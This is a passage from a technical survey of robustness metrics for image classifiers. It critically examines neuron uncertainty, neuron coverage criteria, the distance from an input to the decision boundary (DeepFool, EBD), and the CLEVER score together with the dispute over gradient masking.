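which is zero when the model gives all its probability to one class and highest when it gives every class the same.

Neuron uncertainty can't show disagreement between networks, because it is computed from only one, and it ignores the predicted probabilities. A neuron that detects a cat's ear will have a high variance on a picture with one clear ear and a plain background, even though the network may be quite certain about that picture.

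### What the framework tests

Guo and colleagues plot the mean neuron uncertainty in each layer as curves, on PGD examples, for the same ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 models on ImageNet as before. They draw one general conclusion from all their structural measures together, which is that models with higher accuracy under attack mostly do better on them. They also recommend looking at neuron uncertainty when adjusting a model's structure.

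The paper doesn't state whether a robust model should have high or low neuron uncertainty, though it does give a direction for boundary distance. It doesn't calculate a correlation between neuron uncertainty and robust accuracy, and the ImageNet models have almost no robust accuracy to correlate it with. It also doesn't check whether the images or neurons with the highest values are the ones that fail, or train a model to change the values. The experiments therefore don't test the formula for any of the four purposes of an internal measure.

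### How attacks change the spread of activations

There is more direct evidence about what attacks do to this variance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature map on each image. The square of σ is exactly the variance in Guo and colleagues' formula. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that three things hold with high probability when an attack changes a set of images:

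- The means μ vary less from image to image.
- The average of σ² falls.
- The values of σ² vary less from image to image.

Neuron uncertainty is the average of σ², so if the second claim is right, attacks should lower it. The invented numbers in the neuron sensitivity example happen to fit this prediction. The adversarial map, with rows (1.4, 0.2) and (1.2, 0.5), has a variance of 0.242, less than half the clean map's 0.547.

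To check the claims, Wang, Zhou and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 model, an 18-layer ResNet trained with a form of adversarial training. They used a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a small ℓ2 change that causes an error. Under both attacks, the means and standard deviations, averaged over 512 channels, clustered more tightly than on clean images. They take this to mean that the network represents attacked images more similarly, which makes them harder to tell apart.

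The finding is about clean and attacked images within one model, so it doesn't show whether robust models have higher or lower neuron uncertainty than fragile ones. It does suggest that a better measure would be the ratio of a neuron's variance on adversarial images to its variance on clean ones. Rescaling wouldn't change this ratio, and a value near 1 would mean that the attack had hardly changed the variance.

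To test whether restoring the spread restores robustness, Wang, Zhou and colleagues built a module that adds random noise to each feature map's mean and standard deviation. At the noise setting they used for standard training, the module roughly doubles the variance of the means across a batch of images. With the module active during training, attack and prediction, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 without adversarial training rose from 5.27% to 68.98% under PGD on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy hardly changed.

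This probably isn't evidence that a wider spread makes a model robust. Random noise makes the means differ more from image to image, but it can't restore differences that the attack removed. The noise also changes the gradient at every step of the attack, which can mask gradients much as rounding did in the toy classifier. Wang, Zhou and colleagues write that the robustness of such models drops dramatically under powerful attacks, and they recommend using the module on models that have already been adversarially trained, or for fine-tuning.

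### Attacks on uncertainty estimates

If an evaluator uses uncertainty to flag fragile inputs, an attacker has a reason to manipulate that uncertainty, and can do so without changing the predicted class. When a system sends uncertain predictions to a human reviewer, an over-confidence attack lowers a prediction's entropy so that the system accepts the image without review, while an under-confidence attack raises the entropy and can flood the reviewer with false alarms.

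Ledda and colleagues ran both attacks on 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, using 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 images per dataset. For each image they recorded the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy the attacks reached within the budget. On CIFAR-10, where entropy can't exceed 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), the average span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 across 14 models. On ImageNet, where the limit is 6.91, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 across eight models. So even against robust models, an attacker could move the estimate through about 15% to 40% of its possible range. A fifteenth CIFAR-10 model had an average span of only 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues marked that figure as unreliable because the model's design masks gradients.

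They describe a slight correlation between robust accuracy and resistance to these attacks. The rank correlation between high robust accuracy and a narrow span, calculated from the published figures, is 0.44 for the 14 CIFAR-10 models and 0.55 for the eight ImageNet models. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the model with the narrowest reliable span has a robust accuracy of only 52.48%, while the model with the widest has 63.89%.

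That last model also did worst in a test with unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from ten classes that were not in the models' training data, and used entropy to tell them apart. Without an attack, the model's entropy was higher for the unfamiliar image in 84% of comparisons with a familiar one. After an over-confidence attack on the unfamiliar images at 8/255, this fell to 35%, which is worse than guessing. For the other five models in this test, it fell to between 64% and 68%. A model can therefore have respectable robust accuracy and still give unreliable uncertainty estimates under attack.

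Adversarial training also changes uncertainty when nobody attacks. Ledda and colleagues analyse a simple case with two classes, where the true probability of the first class is z and an attacker can shift the model's predicted probability by β. Adversarial training then has its lowest loss when the model predicts

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model predicts 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. The analysis assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium, but 21 of the 23 real models were under-confident on clean images, as the analysis predicts. High output uncertainty can be a by-product of robust training, so an evaluator shouldn't treat it as a sign of weakness when comparing models.

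These attacks targeted entropy, not neuron variance. But neuron variance is also a smooth function of the image almost everywhere, so an attacker who knows the network could presumably follow its gradient in the same way.

### What coverage criteria count

Neuron coverage adapts an idea from software testing. Engineers record which statements in a program their tests run, because a statement that no test runs may hide a bug. Neuron coverage, in its original form, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test image.

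Guo and colleagues include three finer criteria in their framework. For all three, the evaluator first runs the training images through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. The neuron's two corner regions are the values below and above this range.

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. It is the share of all sections that the test images reach.
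- Boundary coverage is the share of all corner regions, two per neuron, that the test images reach.
- Strong-activation coverage is the share of neurons whose upper corner region the test images reach.

Suppose one neuron's output on the training images ranges from 0 to 2. If k is 4, the sections are 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2. Five test images produce outputs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.9 and 2.3. The first four outputs reach every section except the third, so k-multisection coverage for this neuron is 3/4. The output of 2.3 is in the upper corner region and no output is in the lower one, so boundary coverage is 1/2 and strong-activation coverage is 1/1. For a whole network, the evaluator adds up the counts over all neurons before dividing.

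Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, doubt that the analogy with software holds. When a test runs a new statement, the program does something it had not done before. But a neuron's output changes continuously, and the network's behavior may depend on the whole pattern of activations, so the network doesn't necessarily do anything new when one more neuron passes a threshold.

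Coverage also depends heavily on the settings used to measure it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured ten networks with different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.45, a ResNet-50 had slightly higher neuron coverage than a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 98.0% against 97.3%. At 0.9, it had less than half as much, 20.4% against 43.1%. K-multisection coverage also varied with k, falling from 99.5% to 57.7% for the ResNet-50 as k rose from 10 to 10,000. These experiments don't involve robustness, but they show that which of two models has higher coverage can depend on an arbitrary setting.

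### A property of the test set

Coverage depends on both the model and the images run through it, so it changes when the images change, even if the model stays the same. Guo and colleagues place the three criteria among their measures of test data, and write that a good test set should have high k-multisection coverage. But they also use coverage to judge the model, treating high boundary and strong-activation coverage as a sign that it can't cope with unexpected inputs.

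Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the second reading depends on the attack. The table gives accuracy and strong-activation coverage, in per cent, under PGD and NAttack, which needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

| Training | Accuracy, PGD | Coverage, PGD | Accuracy, NAttack | Coverage, NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| PAT | 35.1 | 2.5 | 35.8 | 2.2 |
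| TRADES | 36.7 | 2.7 | 36.7 | 2.4 |
| ALP | 39.8 | 2.1 | 38.4 | 1.9 |
| AWP | 55.5 | 1.1 | 52.1 | 1.0 |

Coverage ranks the models almost in order of robustness under PGD, but not under NAttack. Under PGD, the standard model has by far the highest coverage, AWP has the lowest, and only PAT and TRADES are out of order. Under NAttack, the standard model still gets every image wrong, but its coverage is 2.0%, in the middle of the range for the defended models. PGD pushes many of the standard model's neurons above their highest values in training, while NAttack makes it misclassify images without doing so. High coverage here reflects how PGD works on a standard model, and an evaluator who used only NAttack would not have seen it.

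The figures near 2% have a simple explanation. Woo, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *K-SNAC*, point out that if training and test images come from the same source, the highest output of a neuron is equally likely to occur on any of them. The chance that it occurs on a test image is therefore

test images / (training images + test images)

Guo and colleagues tested 1,000 images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the expected coverage without any attack is 1,000/51,000, or about 2%. The defended models had coverage between 1.0% and 2.7%, roughly what ordinary photographs would produce. With 10,000 test images, the same model's expected coverage would be 16.7%. In their own experiments, Woo and colleagues found that boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage each had a correlation of 0.97 with test-set size.

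Guo and colleagues also conclude that ℓ∞ attacks produce much higher coverage than other attacks and so exercise more of a network. For k-multisection coverage, this is true only of the standard model on CIFAR-10, where coverage is 93.2% under ℓ∞ PGD and 90.2% under ℓ1 PGD. All four defended models have higher coverage under ℓ1 PGD, including AWP, with 87.0% under ℓ1 and 83.2% under ℓ∞.

### Does coverage track robustness?

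Several groups have tested whether coverage is related to robustness, but they asked different questions. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared the most models, in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks from four families on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They then attacked each network in three ways and retrained it on each set of adversarial examples, which gave 100 models. They calculated eight coverage criteria on each dataset's ordinary test images, so differences between models could not come from different test sets.

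They measured robustness with the CLEVER score and the global Lipschitz constant. CLEVER estimates how large a perturbation has to be before it can change a model's answer, so higher is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a change in the input can grow on its way through the network, so lower is better. The rank correlation between plain neuron coverage and CLEVER was between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, this means they ranked about 58% to 65% of model pairs in opposite orders. Plain neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Strong-activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with CLEVER on CIFAR-10, the only positive result for any criterion.

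Dong and colleagues also compared changes in coverage with changes in robustness. Retraining on examples that added more coverage to the test set did not improve robustness more, for any coverage criterion. Their explanation is that fixing a bug repairs one part of a program, whereas retraining can change the whole network.

The main weakness of this study is how it measures robustness. CLEVER relies on gradients near the image, so gradient masking can distort it, and the Lipschitz constant is a loose bound for deep networks. Neither score measures accuracy under a strong attack. The models may also have varied little in robustness, because Dong and colleagues generated their adversarial examples once, in advance, rather than against the changing model as adversarial training does. A narrow range makes any correlation harder to find. The study is therefore good evidence that coverage doesn't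 follow these two scores, but weaker evidence that it doesn't follow robustness itself.

Yan and colleagues used a better yardstick, accuracy on adversarial examples. With eight models and three datasets, they generated test images with four coverage-guided methods and with PGD and CW, retrained the models on the results, and measured how their quality changed. More coverage did not reliably go with higher quality. Nor did effective adversarial examples always increase coverage. When the coverage-guided methods did find errors, they usually made larger and more visible changes to the image than the gradient attacks did, so some of those errors may come from images outside any reasonable perturbation budget. (Retraining on the images they found protected mainly against the method that had produced them.)

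Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended this work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They too found that quality did not rise with coverage, and they confirmed that coverage-guided methods are less effective than gradient attacks at finding errors and improving robustness.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised coverage on purpose. They added a term to PGD and CW that spreads activity more evenly over a layer, so that silent neurons become active. With it they generated 2,095 test sets, containing more than 200,000 images, for eight models of digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and driving scenes. They then compared coverage with three qualities of a test set, in 64 results for each:

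| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successful attacks | 2 | 33 |
| Realistic images | 1 | 44 |
| Errors spread evenly over classes | 3 | 21 |

Some of the negative results for attack success may come from the experiment's design. An attack that also has to raise coverage can use less of its budget to cause an error, so it will tend to succeed less often. The experiment is still strong evidence against generating test images by maximising coverage, which is what Harel-Canada and colleagues wanted to evaluate. They conclude that raising coverage can make a test set worse in other ways, not that coverage is useless.

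*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for why earlier work credited coverage with finding errors. Adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images are sparse in it. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere and will often reach new sections along the way, which increases coverage even though the search itself is what finds the errors.

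### Coverage as a diagnostic

Woo and colleagues reply that coverage should be used to describe how a model and a test set interact, as a diagnostic rather than a target. It could show which ranges of activation a test set leaves untested, or whether an attack works by driving the neurons of a particular layer unusually high. For example, it can reveal the contrast between PGD and NAttack on the standard ResNet-18.

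The reply answers Harel-Canada and colleagues well, since they manipulated coverage, but it answers Dong and colleagues less well, since they left the test images alone and still found little relation between coverage and their robustness scores. Coverage has to be related to robustness to be useful as a diagnostic for it.

Woo and colleagues propose a new criterion, K-SNAC. It counts a neuron as covered when its output on a test image exceeds its training mean by k standard deviations, whereas strong-activation coverage uses the training maximum as the threshold. They chose k = 1.645 and k = 2.326 so that 5% and 1% of outputs, respectively, would exceed the threshold if the outputs were normally distributed. Across 36 models, K-SNAC correlated with CLEVER scores at −0.58 to −0.75 and with test-set size at only 0.14 to 0.20.

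They find a negative correlation between K-SNAC coverage and the CLEVER score. A high CLEVER score means a robust model, so models with more coverage are less robust, not more robust as they conclude. Dong and colleagues interpret the same sign this way. K-SNAC also correlates positively with the Lipschitz constant, and a higher constant again goes with less robustness. This fits the idea that neurons in fragile models go far outside their usual range.

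A second difficulty is that K-SNAC should be close to 100% for almost any model and test set if 5% of values exceed the threshold. The chance that none of 1,000 test images exceeds it is then 0.95 to the power 1,000, which is practically zero. That alone would make K-SNAC insensitive to the number of images, and differences between models would come from neurons whose outputs are far from normally distributed. The experiment also reused the same 36 models at many test-set sizes and did not measure robust accuracy. It tested standard models on clean images alone, but the others on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. The correlations are worth checking against AutoAttack, with the same images for every model.

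Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined NLC, a 2023 criterion based on the distribution of each layer's outputs. They found that it violates two basic principles of coverage, because adding tests can lower the score and reordering them can change it. They also questioned how the original evaluation had decided which test sets were better. Without a sound way to decide that, a high correlation between NLC and test quality means little.

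## Distance from an input to the decision boundary

Neuron sensitivity and neuron uncertainty change when someone rescales a layer, even though the network's predictions stay the same. The input margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, isn't affected by such rescaling, because a boundary can't move unless some prediction changes.

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose input margin is larger than ε, so the full set of margins determines robust accuracy at every budget. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) proposed two statistics based on the margin. Adversarial frequency is the share of images with a margin of at most ε, and adversarial severity is the average margin among those images.

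An average over all images is less informative. Suppose one model has a margin of 7/255 on every image, while another has 2/255 on half the images and 10/255 on the rest. The first model has the higher average, 7/255 against 6/255, but at a budget of 8/255 its robust accuracy is zero, while the second model's is 50%. Most of the measures below are averages, so they could rank models wrongly even if every distance were exact.

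### The exact distance for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes the score f(x) = w · x + b, and its boundary is where the score is zero. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r, so it reaches the boundary when w · r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w · r is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂. It follows that

‖r‖₂ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

The two sides are equal when r is parallel to w, which gives the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary:

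r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

For the toy classifier, w is (2, −3, 1) and the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) has a score of 0.7. The shortest perturbation that moves the input to the boundary is −0.05 times w, or (−0.1, 0.15, −0.05). The perturbed input is (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), which has a score of zero. The perturbation's length is 0.187, the ℓ2 distance given earlier. The ℓ∞ distance has the sum of the absolute weights as its denominator instead of the ℓ2 norm of w.

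With more than two classes, each rival class k has its own boundary with the predicted class c, and the margin is the distance to the nearest one:

min over k of (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂

The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the predicted class leads one class by 1 and another by 2, and the norms of the weight differences are 2 and 10. The distances are then 0.5 and 0.2, so the boundary with the lower-scoring class is closer. Comparing only the numerators (the numerator is the logit margin when k is the runner-up) would select the wrong class.

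### Why deep networks allow only bounds and estimates

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. Each image lies in a region where no neuron switches on or off, and the linear formula is exact inside that region. But the nearest decision boundary may lie in a different region. Bastani and colleagues wrote the exact problem as constraints, with an either/or choice for each ReLU. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these choices, which is too many to search in a network of useful size.

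One solution is to search only the linear region containing the image, where linear programming can find the nearest adversarial example in that region. If the search finds one at a distance of 0.02, the input margin is at most 0.02. Any successful attack gives an upper bound in the same way. If a closer adversarial example exists, the bound overstates the model's robustness.

A lower bound requires formal verification, also called certification, which took a great deal of computation when researchers devised the measures described here. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that verifying a single input could take a few hours, even for a network with only a few hundred neurons. Several groups therefore settled for estimates, which can be too high or too low.

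Upper bounds are particularly misleading when the attack used to measure the distance also generated the training examples. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned a digit classifier on adversarial examples from an older attack, L-BFGS. The network was then more robust when measured with L-BFGS, but not when measured with their linear program. When they fine-tuned on examples from the linear program instead, robustness improved by both measures.

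### DeepFool

The standard way to compute an upper bound on the ℓ2 margin comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. Their attack applies the linear formula repeatedly:

1. For each rival class, compute the gap between its logit and the predicted class's logit, and the gradient of that gap with respect to the image.
2. Treat the network as if it were linear, with these gradients as its weights. Divide each gap by the norm of its gradient and choose the rival with the smallest result.
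3. Move the image by exactly that distance, straight towards the estimated boundary.
4. If the predicted class has changed, stop. Otherwise, start again from the new point.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just past the boundary.

The length of the final perturbation is the distance estimate.

DeepFool's estimate is close to the true distance for a classifier with two inputs and the score x₁² + x₂² − 1. The boundary is a circle of radius 1, so the point (2, 0) is at a distance of 1. The score there is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so DeepFool moves by 3/4 to (1.25, 0). The next two steps take it to about (1.025, 0) and (1.0003, 0). The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so the method needs the factor of 1.02 to get across. The final estimate is about 1.02.

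From (0.5, 0), inside the circle, the method does worse. The score is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first step is 0.75 long and lands at (1.25, 0), well past the boundary. DeepFool stops there and returns about 0.77, although the true distance is 0.5. (Searching back along the same line would correct the error in this case, but not when the direction itself is wrong.)

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. It usually needed fewer than three steps. For one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for the one-step attack FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, and L-BFGS took more than 50. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, a perturbation of 0.19% was enough to change the classification.

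Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned a network on examples from FGSM, the weaker attack, and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the improvement and missed a drop in robustness after the first epoch, which DeepFool detected.

An upper bound is also tight only in the norm that the attack was built for. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with CW, an ℓ2 attack, and with a multi-step version of FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack. CW had the smaller average ℓ2 distance (0.195, against 0.721 for multi-step FGSM), and multi-step FGSM had the smaller average ℓ∞ distance (0.018, against 0.023 for CW). Evaluations with AutoAttack already include a minimum-distance search, FAB.

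Distance to the decision boundary can reveal changes that accuracy doesn't. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tracked this distance during training and found that the boundary moves closer to both training and test images, even late in training, when accuracy has almost stopped changing. This closeness therefore comes from training, not from the architecture or the starting weights, and adversarial training can counteract it.

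### Empirical Boundary Distance

Empirical Boundary Distance (EBD) uses random directions instead of gradients. It first appeared in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019), and Guo and colleagues included it in their framework. The evaluator draws m random directions at right angles to one another and moves the image along each until the model no longer gives the correct label. With φⱼ(xᵢ) for the distance that image xᵢ travels along direction j,

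EBD = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ φⱼ(xᵢ)

so EBD is the shortest distance for each image, averaged over n images. A larger value is supposed to mean a more robust model.

The search along random directions comes from He, Li and Song's *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (2018). On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 255, they searched along 1,000 directions and checked the prediction every 2 units. They measured distance as root mean square (RMS), which is the ℓ2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. At an RMS distance of 2, a typical colour value has changed by about 2.

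EBD's advantage over gradient attacks is that it needs only the model's predictions, so gradient masking can't inflate it. Rounding the toy classifier's score stops PGD, but a search along a line still finds where the prediction changes.

The definition leaves open how to treat images that the model already misclassifies. Read literally, it gives them a distance of zero, so a model with low clean accuracy would get a low EBD even if its boundaries were far from the images it classifies correctly.

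### Why random directions mislead

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance D. An attacker who knows the shortest direction reaches it after moving by D. In a direction at an angle θ to the shortest one, the distance is

D / cos θ

If cos θ is zero or negative, the line never reaches the boundary at all.

In d dimensions, the squared cosines along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, so their average is 1/d and the cosine for a random direction is typically about 1/√d in size. The distance to the boundary in a typical random direction is therefore about √d times the shortest distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55.

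EBD takes the shortest of many distances, which helps less than one might expect. In high dimensions, the cosines multiplied by √d behave almost like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The largest of 100 such draws is about 2.5 on average, so the best of 100 directions still overstates the distance by a factor of about 22. More directions bring only slow improvement:

| Random directions | Approximate overstatement, CIFAR-10 |
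|---|---|
| 1 (typical) | 55 |
| 100 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 17 |
| 3,072 (a full set) | 16 |

An ImageNet image has 150,528 values at the usual resolution, so the factors are about 388 for a typical direction and 120 for the best of 1,000 directions.

The overstatement can change how models rank because it does not multiply every model's distance by the same factor. Boundaries curve, and they curve differently in different models. At the same minimum distance, a boundary that bends around the image is closer in random directions than a flat one, and a boundary that bends away is further. Adversarial training can also move the boundary away in the few directions an attacker would use while leaving it in place, or even bringing it closer, in the others.

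In experiments by He and colleagues on MNIST, adversarial training brought the decision boundaries closer to clean images in random directions, yet the trained model was far more robust to an actual attack. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 91% of images against the standard model and on 6% against the adversarially trained one. Ranking the two models by distance in random directions would have put them in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the boundaries further away in random directions, so the ranking would have matched the attack results.

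He and colleagues also found that adversarial examples can be hard to recognise from such distances. Their OptMargin attack makes images that stay misclassified under small random noise. On MNIST, neither the shortest nor the median distance over random directions could cleanly separate these images from ordinary ones. A classifier trained on the whole pattern of distances and neighbouring classes did better, with 90.4% accuracy, so random directions provide some information that the minimum distance alone leaves out.

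### EBD and EBD-2 against robust accuracy

Guo and colleagues also introduced a variant, EBD-2, which counts the steps an iterative attack takes to change the predicted label. They suggest the basic iterative method (BIM), essentially PGD without the random start, and use a step size of 0.0005. The table compares both measures with accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD for the models that have all three figures.

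| Network and data | Measure | Standard | PAT | TRADES | ALP | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD accuracy (%) | 0.0 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| | EBD (RMS distance) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| | EBD-2 (steps) | 8.6 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 48.3 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD accuracy (%) | 0.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 | – |
| | EBD (RMS distance) | 35.2 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 45.2 | – |
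| | EBD-2 (steps) | 2.2 | 3.9 | 19.9 | 3.0 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with PGD accuracy is 0.7 for EBD and 0.9 for EBD-2. The five models rank in the same order under AutoAttack as under PGD, so the correlations with AutoAttack accuracy are identical. On ImageNet, the correlation with PGD accuracy is −0.8 for EBD and 0.8 for EBD-2. EBD therefore ranks the four ImageNet models in nearly reverse order. The standard model, which misclassified every PGD example, has almost twice the EBD of PAT, the most accurate model under PGD.

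Correlations across so few models are weak evidence. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the true order, so a random ranking would do this well about 12% of the time. It would reach 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. With four models, a random ranking has a one in six chance of reaching 0.8 or more, and the same chance of −0.8 or less. The ImageNet models also have hardly any robustness to rank.

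The CIFAR-10 result for EBD also depends heavily on the standard model, which any sensible measure should rank last. Among the four defended models alone, the correlation falls to 0.4. EBD ranks AWP first, but it can't distinguish between PAT, TRADES and ALP, whose values are all between 9.0 and 9.3.

If misclassified images counted as zero distance, they might explain part of the reversal on ImageNet, since the defended models have lower clean accuracy than the standard one. But they can't explain all of it, because PAT has the lowest EBD of the four models even though it classifies 74.2% of clean images correctly and TRADES only 40.6%.

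EBD-2 does better because it is itself an attack. Each step changes a colour value by at most 0.0005, so the number of steps times 0.0005 is an upper bound on the ℓ∞ margin. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the averages on CIFAR-10 correspond to about 1.1/255 for the standard model, 6/255 for PAT and 7.8/255 for AWP. A budget of 8/255 is about 63 steps, so a fine-grained attack at that budget would succeed on any image whose label flips within 63 steps. EBD-2 and PGD accuracy therefore summarise nearly the same experiment and should agree. EBD-2 also measures how close each image came to being misclassified, but it has the weaknesses of gradient attacks, including gradient masking.

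Guo and colleagues recommend EBD for evaluating robustness to random noise. The geometry supports this use because random noise moves an input in a random direction. EBD is poor evidence of robustness to an adversary, who doesn't choose directions at random.

### CLEVER and the dispute over gradient masking

CLEVER, which several of the coverage studies used as their standard of robustness, tries to estimate a lower bound on the input margin. Weng and colleagues start from a theorem that extends the linear formula. Let g(x) be the gap between the logits of the predicted class and a rival. If the gradient of g never has a norm above L within some ball around the image, the gap can shrink by at most L for each unit of distance. The image therefore has to move by at least

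g(x) / L

before the rival can win, unless it leaves the ball first. For an ℓ2 distance, both the ball and the gradient use the ℓ2 norm. For ℓ∞, the gradient uses the ℓ1 norm, as in the linear case. For a linear classifier L is just the norm of the weights, and the bound is exact.

The difficulty is finding L, the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the norm of the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest.
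2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This is a distribution for maxima that has an upper limit, and the fitted limit is the estimate of L.
4. Divide g(x) by the estimate, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.
5. For an attack that may aim at any class, repeat the procedure for each rival and take the smallest score.

The fit is needed because the largest slope in a sample is usually below the true maximum. If the gap is 3 and the true L is 12, the bound is 0.25. An evaluator whose largest sampled slope was 6 would report 0.5, twice the distance that the theorem guarantees. The procedure avoids running an attack, but it computes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, while a 20-step PGD attack computes 20.

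The samples may also miss the region that an attack passes through, even though the sampling ball contains it. Nearly all the volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions lies close to its surface, so with the radius of 5 that Weng and colleagues used, practically every random point in an ℓ2 ball is more than 4.9 from the image. On their small CIFAR-10 network, the CW attack needed to move images by only 0.195 on average.

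Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with attack distances on 11 networks. For most networks, the average score was below the average attack distance, as a lower bound should be. But on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score was higher than the distance found by CW for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the easiest target class was 0.599, more than twice the CW distance of 0.262. These scores were too high, because a lower bound can't exceed the length of a successful attack.

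CLEVER had mixed results in ranking models. The rank correlation between its ℓ2 scores and CW distances for attacks on any class, calculated from the published averages, is 0.8 for the four CIFAR-10 networks and 0.4 for the four MNIST networks. Both sets are tiny, and none of the networks was adversarially trained.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network, rounding each input value to one of a fixed number of levels. With 255 levels between 0 and 1, the rounding barely changes the image. But as with the rounded toy classifier, every gradient CLEVER samples is zero. CLEVER therefore estimates L as zero and gives the network the highest possible score, although the network is as fragile as before.

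The theorem doesn't cover staircases, because they jump and so have no maximum slope. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very narrow ramp. The resulting function meets the theorem's conditions, but the ramps can be so narrow that the random points almost certainly miss them. He added that rounding errors in a computer can have the same effect by accident, for example when a neuron saturates and its gradient becomes exactly zero. CLEVER does not detect when this happens.

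Weng and colleagues answered that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can use a technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which keeps the staircase when computing predictions but ignores it when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two forms of preprocessing that mask gradients. The average scores for the runner-up class were:

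| Preprocessing | CLEVER score (ℓ2) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

Masking no longer inflated the score. They also argued that CLEVER avoids softmax saturation, another common form of masking, because it uses the logits.

The reply deals with the staircase if the evaluator knows it is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to a user who knows about the masking and can remove it. The reply doesn't address his complaint about silent failures, where nobody knows that a gradient is misleading. BPDA was developed to help attacks get past the same defences, so an evaluator who can use it to repair CLEVER can usually repair PGD too. CLEVER therefore has no clear advantage over an attack when gradients are masked.

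The same reply introduced a second-order version, which also considers how quickly the gradient changes. For the ℓ2 norm, let b be the norm of the gradient at the image, and a the largest curvature of g within the ball. The bound is then

(−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x))) / a

capped at the radius, as before. When the curvature is close to zero, this becomes g(x)/b, the linear formula again. The bound requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't apply to ordinary ReLU networks. In a test on a small CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, the two versions gave similar averages, 0.057 for the original and 0.051 for the second-order score, when the target was the least likely class. CW needed 0.310. The additional mathematics did not close the gap.

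### Boundary thickness

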